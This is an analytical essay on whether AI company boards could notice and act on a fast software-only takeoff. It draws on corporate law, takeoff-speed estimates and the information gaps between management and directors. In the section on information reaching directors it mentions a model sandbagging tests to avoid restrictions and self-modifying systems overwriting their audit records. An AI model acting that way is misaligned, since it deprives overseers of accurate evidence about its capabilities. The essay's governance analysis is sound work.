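# Whether AI company boards can act in time during a software-only takeoff

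## What boards do, and why a fast takeoff tests them

A board of directors holds final authority over a corporation. The directors choose the chief executive, approve the company's largest commitments and oversee its risks. The chief executive and the other officers, together called management, run the company day to day. At a frontier developer, a company that trains AI models at or near the most capable level of its time, the board is one of the few bodies that can legally overrule the chief executive on safety. Some researchers expect that once AI systems can do AI research, years of progress could arrive in months or weeks. It is unclear whether a board could notice such a jump, understand it, decide what to do and enforce its decision.

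Whether boards can act in time matters a great deal because public authorities see little of what happens inside these companies. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to send the state quarterly summaries of the risks from using their own models internally, but *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) found no mechanism for verifying those summaries independently. Executives of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House on September 29, 2026. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), which criticizes the commitment, says that it leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose sanctions. *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes the leading companies as building a national structure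 for governing themselves.

### The board and management

Most of the relevant company law is Delaware's. Almost all the companies closest to building self-improving AI are incorporated there, according to *The Ungovernable Machine*, a March 2026 Stanford Law School post on the duties of their boards. Section 141 of the state's corporation law, in the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, places a company's business under the direction of its board unless the company's charter provides otherwise. Shareholders elect the directors and can usually remove them, but they have no right to run the business themselves. Open Casebook, an online law textbook, describes the board's authority over management decisions as exclusive. Directors hold that authority as a group and normally use it by majority vote at a meeting where more than half of them are present.

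The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*, a short guide to directors' duties, lists long-term strategy and the hiring and firing of executives among the board's decisions. Some major transactions also need the shareholders' consent. Officers handle almost everything else, which at an AI company would ordinarily include hiring researchers, dividing computing power among projects, scheduling training runs and launching most products.

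Directors therefore work largely from what officers tell them. The law fully protects a director who relies in good faith on an officer's report, although Delaware also expects directors to read such reports critically. Under the business judgment rule, courts will not second-guess directors who have no conflict of interest and decide carefully and in good faith, even when the decision turns out badly.

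Boards of the large American companies in the S&P 500 index meet an average of 7.1 times a year, or about once every seven weeks, according to the executive search firm Spencer Stuart (2025). The number of meetings ranged from two to 28, and about a third of boards met five times or fewer. Much of the work happens in committees, smaller groups of directors that oversee matters such as the accounts and executive pay. Boards also add meetings in a crisis, and according to Korn Ferry's *Meeting Less, Talking More?* (2025), one survey found that 40 percent hold weekly or monthly calls between formal meetings. Frontier developers need not work at this pace, but it is the pace corporate boards are used to.

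### Public benefit corporations and nonprofit control

Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation must try to increase its long-run value for shareholders, and may consider other people's interests only as a means to that end. A public benefit corporation is also a for-profit company, but section 365 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires its directors to balance shareholders' financial returns against the interests of the people the company materially affects and a public purpose written into its charter. OpenAI's commercial company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations.

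The form lets directors forgo profit, but outsiders can do little to make them do so. Directors owe no duty to the members of the public who stand to benefit. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing requirement, and those who sue must together own at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million, if that is less.

In a July 2026 case, Delaware's Court of Chancery held that directors of a public benefit corporation, unlike ordinary directors, need not pursue the highest price for shareholders when control of the company changes hands (Greco and Guarnera, 2026, *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*). The court dismissed the suit under a provision that protects any informed and disinterested balancing decision, unless no person of sound judgment would have approved it. The dispute was over a financing deal for a company short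 of cash, so applying the ruling to AI safety takes some inference. Still, the same provision should protect a board that gave up revenue by holding back a model, provided the directors knew what they were deciding, which is harder when the facts are technical and a few weeks old.

Under nonprofit control, a nonprofit, which has no shareholders to pay, has the power to choose the directors of a for-profit company. OpenAI is the main example. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of the commercial company and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. This power comes from special voting rights. The Foundation's 26 percent stake at the October 2025 restructuring would not have been enough by itself. Anthropic instead has a trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose most of its directors.

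### Software-only takeoff and internal deployment

A software-only takeoff, also called a software intelligence explosion, is a period of very fast AI progress driven by AI systems improving AI software, with little or no growth in computing hardware. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes the mechanism as a feedback loop. AI systems find better training algorithms, data or ways to use computing power while a model runs. Those improvements go into a more capable model, which then searches for the next ones.

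AI could also speed up its own progress through hardware, by designing better chips or running robots that build more of them, but these routes are slower than improving software. A new chip factory takes years to build, and producing a new chip design in quantity takes many months. Training a new leading model took about three months when Davidson and colleagues wrote, and refining a model after its main training takes much less time.

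The difference matters to a board because directors are normally asked to approve a very large purchase of chips. A software improvement requires no such purchase, so it could produce a capability jump, meaning a gain that arrives in weeks or months but would have taken a year or more at recent rates, without anything coming before the board.

Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, including for AI research, before or without public release. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, reserve the term for systems available only to their developer. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, consider this too narrow because a publicly released model may also write its developer's training code or run its safety tests. They instead define internally deployed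 models by the sensitive work the models do. This broader definition is reasonable, since the feedback loop could run on a released model too. But an unreleased model is harder for a board to oversee, because nobody outside the company has used it and so no customer, journalist or independent researcher can tell the directors something that management has not.

Internal models can also have more freedom than public ones. Kwon and Casper note that companies often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and that an internal system may be allowed to change experimental code or launch training runs.

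### What would count as acting

A board acts, in the sense that matters here, when its decision changes what the company does with its models, or who may examine them, while the change can still make a difference. It might do so in several ways:

- Pausing a training run. This delays the next model. The current model can go on looking for improvements in the meantime, including refinements that need no long training run. Anthropic has argued that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, Scientific American reports, but one company's board can pause only its own.
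- Limiting internal deployment. The board could bar a model from AI research, cap the computing power it gets, or require people to review every change it makes to training code. Of all the measures this bears most directly on a software-only takeoff, because the loop runs on internal use.
- Withholding a release. This keeps a dangerous model away from the public. It does nothing to stop the same model from doing research inside the company, and it could even free computing power for that research.
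- Calling in outsiders, such as auditors, government testers or independent scientists. The models stay as they are, but the directors gain a source of information other than management.
- Replacing the chief executive. This is the bluntest of the measures, and the threat of it stands behind all the others. A successor would still need time to learn what is going on.

Asking management for another briefing would not count as acting. Deciding to let the work continue could count, if the directors understood the jump in capabilities and weighed the alternatives, though to outsiders it would look much the same as if the board had never noticed the jump.

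### The argument that boards cannot act in time

The case against relying on boards has six premises.

1. Capabilities could jump within weeks or months. At least one person in a position to oversee such a jump thinks so: Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, wrote that automated AI research could accelerate capabilities very rapidly, and very soon.
2. The decisive choices would then fall inside the company, many of them before any public release. The loop starts when someone assigns a model to AI research, and that can happen months before anyone discusses a launch. Stix and colleagues expect the most advanced systems to go to work inside their developers first, and some perhaps never to leave.
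3. Directors learn of the jump from the management they oversee. Boards do not run technical audits themselves, as Stanford Law School's post points out; management runs them and passes on the results. The gap between what management knows and what directors know is called information asymmetry. It can do damage without any dishonesty, since officers may be slow to grasp what their own systems can do.
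4. Directors must be able to judge what they hear. Fast progress makes this harder. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) raises the possibility that AI systems will produce results that people struggle to follow, for example because they rest on new mathematics, and that time pressure will make human decisions careless.
5. Directors must meet, decide and have the legal power to bind management. Enough of them have to be reachable, a majority has to agree, and the decision has to be one that the company's charter and contracts leave to them.
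6. The decision must survive resistance from investors, staff and founders. OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, and he was back four days later after a revolt by employees and pressure from investors, as Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, recounts.

If the first two premises hold, a board has a few weeks to get sound information, judge it, reach a valid decision and defend it. It must do all four, so a board that looks adequate at each could still be unlikely to succeed overall. For illustration, if it had an independent 80 percent chance at each, it would succeed at all four about 41 percent of the time. Real chances would not be independent. For example, a board with its own technical staff would be better at both getting information and judging it, so this calculation may understate its overall chance.

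Boards of slower-moving companies have the same weaknesses, but they often have time to correct for them. A board that management misinforms in January can find out in April, hire its own experts and reverse course by the summer. In a software-only takeoff, the company might have used the new model to build its successor before the April meeting. The argument therefore depends heavily on speed. If jumps take a year or more, all that remains is the ordinary complaint that directors rely too much on executives.

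### The reply: deciding in advance

The main reply is that a board can make decisions in advance that it would not have time to make during a takeoff. It can do this by adopting triggers, which are conditions that start a required action without a new decision. For example, the board might rule that once a model reaches a certain score on a test of AI research ability, nobody may use it to train a successor until a safety review is complete. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites several earlier proposals for pauses of this general kind, and one for a mandatory delay before a company may use any new model for AI research.

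A board can also hand its powers to a smaller group that is easier to assemble. Delaware law allows a committee of even one director to exercise most of the board's authority over the business. An older research agenda, *Corporate governance for frontier AI labs*, recommends committees that can stop a model's deployment and perhaps its training. It also recommends procedures that begin when certain incidents are discovered, such as pausing research or notifying a regulator. Stix and colleagues propose adding a permanent body to oversee internal deployment, with a technical team to monitor it.

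These arrangements would mainly relieve the pressure on meeting and deciding. They would also let directors do some of their judging early, with time to take advice, although someone has to choose the threshold. *Comprehension Audits* treats that choice as an unsolved problem for measures of how far a company has automated its research, because nobody has established which reading means too much risk. The board would also still depend on management, whose staff would normally run the test and report the score. If the score triggers a halt, the investors, employees and founders who would have fought a board's decision have the same reasons to fight a rule.

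## How fast a software-only takeoff could run

How much time a board would have depends on how fast AI could improve its own software. The published estimates come from a handful of researchers using simple economic models, and most measure time from the point when AI systems can do every part of AI research. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) call such systems ASARA, for "AI Systems for AI R&D Automation", and think of them as able to replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company. Nobody has built such a system yet, and the estimates cover what would follow if somebody did, not when that might happen.

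### The feedback loop

In this literature, software means nearly everything that improves an AI system except more hardware: the model's design, the training method, the data, and the tools around the model when it runs. When a company first sets its new system to work on AI research, it has enough chips to run far more copies than there are leading human researchers today. Once the company adopts the improvements these copies find, the feedback loop can speed up, because the same chips can do more research by running more copies, or faster or more capable ones.

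Each round adds labor but also uses up some of the easier discoveries, so the next improvement takes more work to find. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on which effect is stronger.

### Returns to research

Researchers express that balance as r, the number of times software doubles when the total research effort ever put into it doubles. Software doubles, in the sense used here, when the same chips can do twice as much useful research, as if the company could run twice as many copies of its AI.

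The threshold is 1. To see why, suppose the AI workforce grows in proportion to the quality of the software. To double its cumulative research effort, the company must do as much research as it has done so far, so each doubling takes twice as much work as the one before.

- If r is 1, a doubling of effort doubles the software and therefore the workforce. Twice as many workers face twice as much work, and the next doubling takes the same time as the last.
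- If r is 2, the software doubles twice and the workforce quadruples. The next doubling takes half as long, the one after that a quarter as long, and progress accelerates.
- If r is 0.5, the workforce grows only about 1.4 times. The next doubling takes about 1.4 times as long, and progress slows down.

Eth and Davidson estimated r by comparing how fast AI software has improved with how fast the number of researchers has grown. They concluded that software has probably improved faster, which would put r above 1. If so, the first fully automated research systems could produce far more advanced ones within months, without additional chips.

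Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, turns this into a simulation. It estimates r from data that the research group Epoch AI collected on image-recognition systems, then adjusts the estimate for ways a takeoff would differ.

| Step in the estimate | r after this step |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's data on the efficiency of training image-recognition systems | 1.4 |
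| Efficient training also buys more capable models | 2.8 |
| Further gains from refining and equipping a model after its main training | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger hardware on which to discover new methods | 1.7 |
| Improvements become harder to find by 2030 | 1.2 |

The simulation uses a range of 0.4 to 3.6 around the final figure of 1.2, which gives roughly a 60 percent chance that progress accelerates at first.

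When r is 1.2, progress accelerates slowly. In the simulation, each doubling of software multiplies the time needed for the next one by 2 to the power p(1/r − 1), where p measures how much extra parallel labor speeds up research. With p at its central value of 0.3, each doubling takes only about 3 percent less time than the last. The simulation also lowers r as software approaches its ultimate limits, so in the central case progress soon begins to slow. Most of the speed comes from the boost the company gets on the day it automates its research.

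### How much progress in how little time

To estimate that initial boost, Forethought assumes the company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Five AI researchers surveyed about this situation expected overall progress to be 2 to 20 times as fast, and their typical answer implies software progress about 10 times as fast. Other methods gave software speedups of 15, 21 and 28 times. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower central value of 8, within a range of 2 to 32, partly because earlier, weaker AI systems will already have found many of the easy improvements.

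They also assume that about half of recent AI progress came from software and the other half from more computing power. If software improves 8 times as fast while the stock of chips stays fixed, a company makes about four years of ordinary progress per year. Progress ends when software reaches its limits, which they estimate are between 6 and 16 years' worth of progress away. This is perhaps their shakiest input, since it rests on guesses about how much better a learning system could be than a human brain.

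The simulation gives these probabilities:

| Progress at recent rates | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

The four-month column matters more for a board. Before rounding, the chance of at least three years' progress is 57 percent within one year and 41 percent within four months, so about seven in ten of the simulated takeoffs that fit three years of progress into one year also fit it into four months. Three years of progress took OpenAI from GPT-2, a 2019 model that could barely stay on topic, to the first ChatGPT.

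Davidson and Houlden exclude all human delays, such as pauses to understand a result, check that a system is safe or take legal advice. Their figures therefore estimate how fast a takeoff would run if neither the board nor anyone else slowed the work. A company that kept people in the loop would move more slowly, and its directors would have some control over how much more slowly.

### AI 2027 and its successor

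The best-known faster forecast accompanies *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025. In the scenario, a company has an AI that outperforms the best human programmers in March 2027, and superintelligence (AI far better than the best people at every intellectual task) by the end of the year. The forecast relies less on r. It starts from estimates of how long human researchers would need to reach each milestone unaided, then shortens those times according to how much AI would help.

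That help grows during the takeoff. According to Forethought's account of the forecast, the superhuman programmer makes software progress about 5 times as fast, and a superhuman AI researcher makes it about 417 times as fast. The 417-fold figure explains most of the difference between this forecast and the slower estimates, because Forethought's starting system is closer to the programmer. The two approaches still overlap, since by a rough calculation Davidson and Houlden's simulation gives about a 20 percent chance of a takeoff faster than the *AI 2027* median.

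The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has since built the AI Futures Model, which simulates the automation of coding and then of research judgment as one continuous process. The model is fairly conservative about the early gains from faster work. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, AI in this model would have to make researchers work about 8 times as fast to double the pace of overall progress. Redwood's own guess is about 5 times. Either way, employees can feel that AI has transformed their company while its models improve only modestly faster, so a board that hears mainly about productivity could overestimate how far a takeoff has gone.

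### Reasons it could be slower

**Computing power for experiments.** A software-only takeoff adds few chips for testing new ideas. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. Davidson and Houlden point out that the most informative experiments are about as large as the leading training runs. Companies have never been able to run many experiments that large, so growth in computing power has not increased their number.

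The objection that most lowers the odds of ten years of progress in one concerns the formula in Davidson and Houlden's simulation, which assumes that extra labor can always make up for some of the missing computing power. If research needs the two in nearly fixed proportions, another million automated researchers would mostly wait for chips. Researchers interviewed for *AI 2027* thought they would progress about 40 percent more slowly with a tenth of the computing power, which gives that assumption some support. But this was an opinion about a tenfold shortage, while full automation as Forethought defines it would multiply labor by 900 and leave the chips unchanged.

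Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, two skeptics whom Forethought cites, doubt that a software-only takeoff would improve algorithms more than tenfold. Even a tenfold gain might be enough to affect whether boards can act in time. The computing power behind leading models, adjusted for better algorithms, has grown about tenfold a year, so another tenfold gain would equal about one year of recent progress, which would still be a jump in capability if it arrived within a few months.

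A company that needs three months to train each new model cannot produce a new generation every fortnight, but it could use some of its software gains to shorten training. Davidson and Houlden tested this by assuming that training time halves whenever the pace of software progress doubles. With this assumption, the pace doubles after six doublings of software, compared with about five in their original central estimate. Their estimate of the chance of three years' progress in one year hardly changed.

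That result depends on the assumption that companies can keep shortening their training runs without losing quality. The assumption is more plausible for a year-long takeoff than for a three-week one, which would have to rely almost entirely on refining existing models or on very short runs.

Adding researchers brings diminishing returns because they duplicate each other's work and wait for each other's results. Forethought's central assumption already treats this penalty as severe, with a doubling of researchers making software progress only about 23 percent faster. But AI researchers can also think faster, which avoids much of the problem. Davidson and Houlden calculate that 30 times as many researchers make progress 2.8 times as fast, while researchers who think 30 times as fast make it 5.5 times as fast. Combining the two gives a fifteenfold boost, which is one of their estimates.

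The equations can make the inputs look better founded than they are. The table of adjustments to r begins with one measured quantity, from image recognition, and nearly every later step is a judgment. Removing only the allowance for refining models after their main training lowers the final figure from 1.2 to about 0.8, below the threshold for acceleration. A company that began at 8 times the old pace would still stay fast for some time, because with r at 0.8 each doubling at first takes only about 4 or 5 percent longer than the last. But the case for a fast takeoff would then depend more on that initial boost, an estimate based largely on the opinions of a few researchers about a kind of system that none of them has used.

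Davidson and Houlden concede most of this, calling their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and putting little faith in its exact numbers. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, is more cautious. It says existing evidence is too thin to forecast where automated research will lead, and that an extreme takeoff may be hard to detect in advance or to rule out. So the 60 percent is best read as "more likely than not, according to people who have thought about it carefully". A board needs little more precision than that to decide whether to prepare, though it would need more to decide when to stop a project.

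### Where automation stood in late 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published measures of how far AI had taken over their own research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* tracks how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee the AI agents doing it, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic's model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), up from under 1 percent in February. These are Anthropic's own estimates, based on ratings from its own models, and people supervised the work that Claude led.

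The rise is steep, but AI's share of the work does not measure how much faster the work gets done. If Claude had done its 26 percent instantly while everything else took as long as before, the work as a whole would have gone about 1.35 times as fast. By the same arithmetic, a tenfold speed-up requires AI to take over at least 90 percent of the work. The tasks left to people can hold progress back until late in the process, then stop doing so quite suddenly as AI takes over the last of them. Directors who watch only the overall pace might see little to alarm them for a long time.

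OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, AI agents in OpenAI's research organization were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every human workday. Before June, the agents had worked less in total than the people. The typical researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day.

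People still directed much of the work. In the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed someone to intervene at least once, and agents did very little high-level planning. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), a follow-up post in November reported that agents completed without help 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but failed 75 percent of the complex coding tasks involved in running models efficiently. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028.

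The best evidence on speed comes from METR, an outside nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. It spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining Anthropic's data on its models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at roughly twice the earlier rate on well-defined tasks, and that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. Lorica (2026) writes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI's help. Estimates of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and the figure was 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models.

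METR also found no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, which counts somewhat against the objections about computing power and parallel work. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. The report adds that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations.

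Other figures look inconsistent with METR's because they measure different things. In August, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view that some colleagues dispute, calculated that AI coding tools had more than doubled the output of a typical Anthropic researcher. He based this on the amount of code that Anthropic's staff merged per day, which was eight times as high in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa measured labor, whereas METR measured the improvement of models, and by Redwood's or the AI Futures Project's conversion, doubling a researcher's output would fall far short of doubling the pace of progress. If METR is right that the pace doubled, then either labor had sped up far more than Kwa's minimum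 by the autumn, or it converts into progress more readily than those forecasters thought.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a prominent forecaster, had predicted a smaller speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz puts progress several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline and says that a naive extrapolation would bring full automation in less than a year. That is much sooner than OpenAI's target date, but the trend has too few points for the extrapolation to deserve much trust. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure. For example, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR found the company's Claude Mythos Preview model could work on tasks at least 16 hours long,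 near the upper end of what METR's tests could then measure.

### From speed to board time

At a speed of three years of progress per year, nine months of progress would happen in the 13 weeks between quarterly board meetings. At ten years per year, two and a half years of progress would happen between meetings, and about ten weeks of progress would happen in a single week.

| Years of progress per year | Basis for the figure | Progress in one week | Progress in 13 weeks | Time to make one year of progress |
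|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | METR's estimate for Anthropic in late 2026 | 2 weeks | 6 months | 26 weeks |
| 3 | Forethought: about 60% likely, averaged over a year | 3 weeks | 9 months | 17 weeks |
| 10 | Forethought: about 20% likely, averaged over a year | 10 weeks | 2.5 years | 5 weeks |
| 30 | Forethought: about 10% likely, averaged over four months | 7 months | 7.5 years | 12 days |

The METR row is the only one that describes something that has happened. It is only roughly comparable to the others because it uses a somewhat later baseline, March 2024 to October 2025.

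An average pace overstates how much time a board would have near the end of a takeoff, because an accelerating process makes much of its progress late. Suppose a company progresses at the ordinary pace for one quarter, then at two, three and six times that pace in the next three. It would make three years of progress in the year, as in the second row, but 18 months of that would come in the final quarter, twice what the average suggests. Directors who had scheduled their meetings based on the pace of the first two quarters would be far behind by the fourth.

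Boards also see progress in jumps, because a company's best model improves most visibly when a new one is released. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on February 5, 2026 and Claude Mythos Preview on April 7. In those two months, the company's score on an index that combines many capability tests rose by about 8 points, according to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a forecaster's analysis of Anthropic's charts. At the earlier rate, this would have taken about six months, or 8.6 months by Anthropic's fitted trend. Mythos Preview may also have been a larger model trained with more computing power, so the episode is weak evidence about how fast software alone can drive progress. But it does show that a large gain can fall entirely between two board meetings, such as one at the start of February and the next in early May.

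The central estimates are all of a takeoff lasting months. Eth and Davidson expect dramatic advances "within months" if a takeoff occurs. Davidson and Houlden think that progress averaged over a year could easily be more than 3 times as fast as before and might be more than 10 times as fast, but they rule out 30 times unless AI research finds a fundamentally new approach. *AI 2027* is toward the fast end of the same range. At three years of progress per year, a year's worth of progress takes about 17 weeks, enough time for a typical large company's board to meet two or three times.

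Support for a takeoff lasting weeks is older and less specific. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in 2014 that AI might pass from human level to superintelligence in days or weeks, though he was unsure of the speed. In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on AI risk, thought it could take anywhere from years to seconds. Neither had data on modern AI systems, and a takeoff that fast would have to overcome the shortage of chips and the length of training runs. Paul Christiano's September 2026 warning of very rapid acceleration is compatible with either timescale. But a board could run out of time even in a much slower takeoff than Bostrom described. At ten years of progress per year, which Forethought considers unlikely but far from negligible, a year's worth of progress would take about five weeks, and an ordinary board might not meet in that time.

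## What directors are told

Even a board that met every week would know only what others told it. At a frontier developer, the first people to notice a capability jump would probably be researchers who saw a new model complete work that the old one could not. The news would normally have to pass through a safety team and then the chief executive before it reached the directors, so it could arrive late or sound less important than it was.

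### From the research team to the board

Developers may not recognize a jump in capability at first. A surprisingly good test result can come from a bug, or from test questions that leaked into the training data, so careful researchers repeat the test before they tell anyone. There may also be no test result. Stix and colleagues think developers may learn much of what their systems can do by using them at work. Each team would then see only part of the jump, and it might be nobody's job to combine what the teams saw.

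Some of the evidence could disappear before anyone sees it. A model with goals of its own might deliberately do badly on a test to avoid restrictions, which researchers call sandbagging. Records can also be lost. According to Stanford Law School, when an AI system changes its own code or training procedure, each round of changes can overwrite the records that connect a result to the decision behind it. Without permanent logs, management can't audit these changes and so can't report on them to the board.

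The safety team turns what researchers have seen into a judgment about risk, and the warning can easily be weakened in the process. Suppose a model did three weeks of a researcher's work in a day, but only on two projects out of five. The chief executive might read about "strong but uneven gains on research tasks". That summary would be accurate, but it would not prompt a director to act.

The chief executive strongly influences what the board hears and when. Telling directors early gives them a chance to stop the work and adds people who could leak the news to a competitor. A chief executive who has watched models improve every month may also sincerely think that this month's progress is normal.

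Some executives are also directors. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before its stock market listing, chief executive Dario Amodei sits on the board and president Daniela Amodei chairs it. These two directors therefore already know what management knows, but the others still depend on them to pass it on.

Directors can hear about a jump late even when nobody behaves badly, because small delays add up. Suppose researchers take two weeks to convince themselves the jump is real, the safety team takes three weeks to test the model and write up the results, and management takes a week to decide what to say. If the board meets every seven weeks, the directors then wait another three and a half weeks on average, for a total of nine and a half. If the company is making three years of progress per year, it will have made more than six months of further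 progress by the time they hear. At ten years per year, it will have made nearly two years of further progress.

### Internal deployment without a briefing

A public launch creates deadlines. Someone has to set a date, approve a price and prepare for questions from the press, and directors will expect an explanation from the chief executive if they first learn about a major product from the newspaper. Internal deployment has no launch date, and nothing about it requires a research team to tell the board before it starts using a new model.

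AI companies can use a model internally long before they release it. Stix and colleagues report that OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. OpenAI also finished Voice Engine, a speech model, in late 2022 and made it available in early 2024, a delay they praise as caution because the company used the time for safety work. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that Anthropic had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out. These cases don't show that directors were uninformed, but a board that relied on launches for its information could be half a year behind. At three years of progress per year, that lag would equal a year and a half of progress.

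Directors may not be able to try the model themselves either. A company might open an internal model to all its staff, to certain teams or only to its leaders. In a footnote, Stix and colleagues consider possible cases in which the chief executive and other senior officers have access but the board does not, or in which only the chief executive does. They do not say that any company works this way. If one did, its directors could not compare a briefing with what the model does.

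Companies also have weaker reasons to examine an internal model closely. Thorough testing before a launch protects a company's reputation and improves the product for customers, but an internal model has no customers. The safety team might therefore have less to report.

### What OpenAI's directors say they were not told

The best-known case of an AI company's directors knowing less than its management comes from OpenAI, before the board removed Sam Altman in November 2023. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to remove him, later said that the board had no advance notice of ChatGPT's launch a year before his removal. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," she told an interviewer (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment from Fortune, Hetzner's magazine.

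The board's experience with GPT-4 is more relevant to a takeoff. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety committee, and in the winter of 2022 Altman told the board that the committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to the model. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Altman also did not tell the board that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. These details come from *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an account by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, who relied on insiders.

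The directors were also surprised to learn that Altman personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund, so OpenAI's investors would not share in its profits. Altman said he did not benefit from the fund. Even if that is true, the directors had been overseeing him without knowing about a financial arrangement they would have wanted to examine.

Toner was a party to the dispute, so her account deserves some caution. Her claim about GPT-4 is specific, though, and documents can settle what a committee approved. The GPT-4 episode is also the most worrying one, because a director who hears that a safety committee has approved something will usually stop asking about it. A false report of approval can therefore do more damage than no report at all.

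None of these episodes involved a capability jump, and Toner has rejected the theory that a technical advance frightened the board. They are evidence of how long directors can take to lose trust in what management reports to them. According to Toner, Altman always had an innocent-sounding explanation, and the four directors who removed him concluded only after years of this that they could not believe what he told them. A software-only takeoff might include only two or three important briefings, too few for directors to notice a pattern.

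The directors got some of their information without going through the chief executive. OpenAI's chief technology officer, Mira Murati, told board members of her doubts about his leadership. She, Toner and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who also sat on the board, began to document what he had done. The information was useful, but getting it depended on a senior executive being willing to take the risk.

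### The duty of oversight

Delaware law gives directors a reason to build a more dependable reporting system. Under the duty of oversight, also called the Caremark duty after a 1996 case, they must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that reports the company's central risks to them, and they must respond to its warnings. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court made this part of directors' duty of loyalty. Shareholders who sue must therefore allege not just carelessness but bad faith, meaning that directors knew they were failing to do their job. The charter clauses that commonly protect directors from paying damages for careless decisions do not cover bad faith.

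*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made such suits easier to bring. It concerned Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. A shareholder alleged that the board had no system for informing directors about food safety, the company's most important risk, and the Delaware Supreme Court let the suit continue.

In 2021 the Court of Chancery did the same for a suit against Boeing's directors over the 737 MAX, after two crashes that killed 346 people. According to Stanford Law School, the board lacked a proper system for reporting on safety when the program began, then disregarded safety problems once the aircraft were in service.

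Two cases from 2020 are close to the situation of an AI company. One concerned AmerisourceBergen, whose subsidiary illegally repackaged cancer drugs. The court saw a substantial likelihood of liability because management knew of the problems but the information had not reached the board. In *Hughes v. Hu*, the directors had an audit committee, but the court did not accept its mere existence as a defense because it had failed to follow up on years of warnings. All these rulings came early in the litigation and allowed the suits to proceed without deciding whether any director had to pay.

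Stanford Law School argues that boards of companies deploying self-improving AI are already exposed under this duty. Anthropic's directors, at least, would find it hard to deny that the safety of self-improving AI is central to their business. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing to mean that the company has told investors self-improving AI is the core of its business plan and that it will lose to rivals without it.

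A court might still not extend the duty that far, and the post concedes that none has yet. *Marchand* involved physical danger in a regulated industry. In 2022 the Court of Chancery dismissed a similar suit against the directors of SolarWinds, after attackers had used the company's software to break into thousands of customers' networks. The shareholders had not pleaded facts that showed bad faith, and Delaware courts have been reluctant to hold directors liable for failing to monitor a business risk when no law was broken. California's SB 53 helps shareholders on this last point because it requires a safety framework and reports on internal use. A board that ignored these would be neglecting a legal obligation as well as a business risk.

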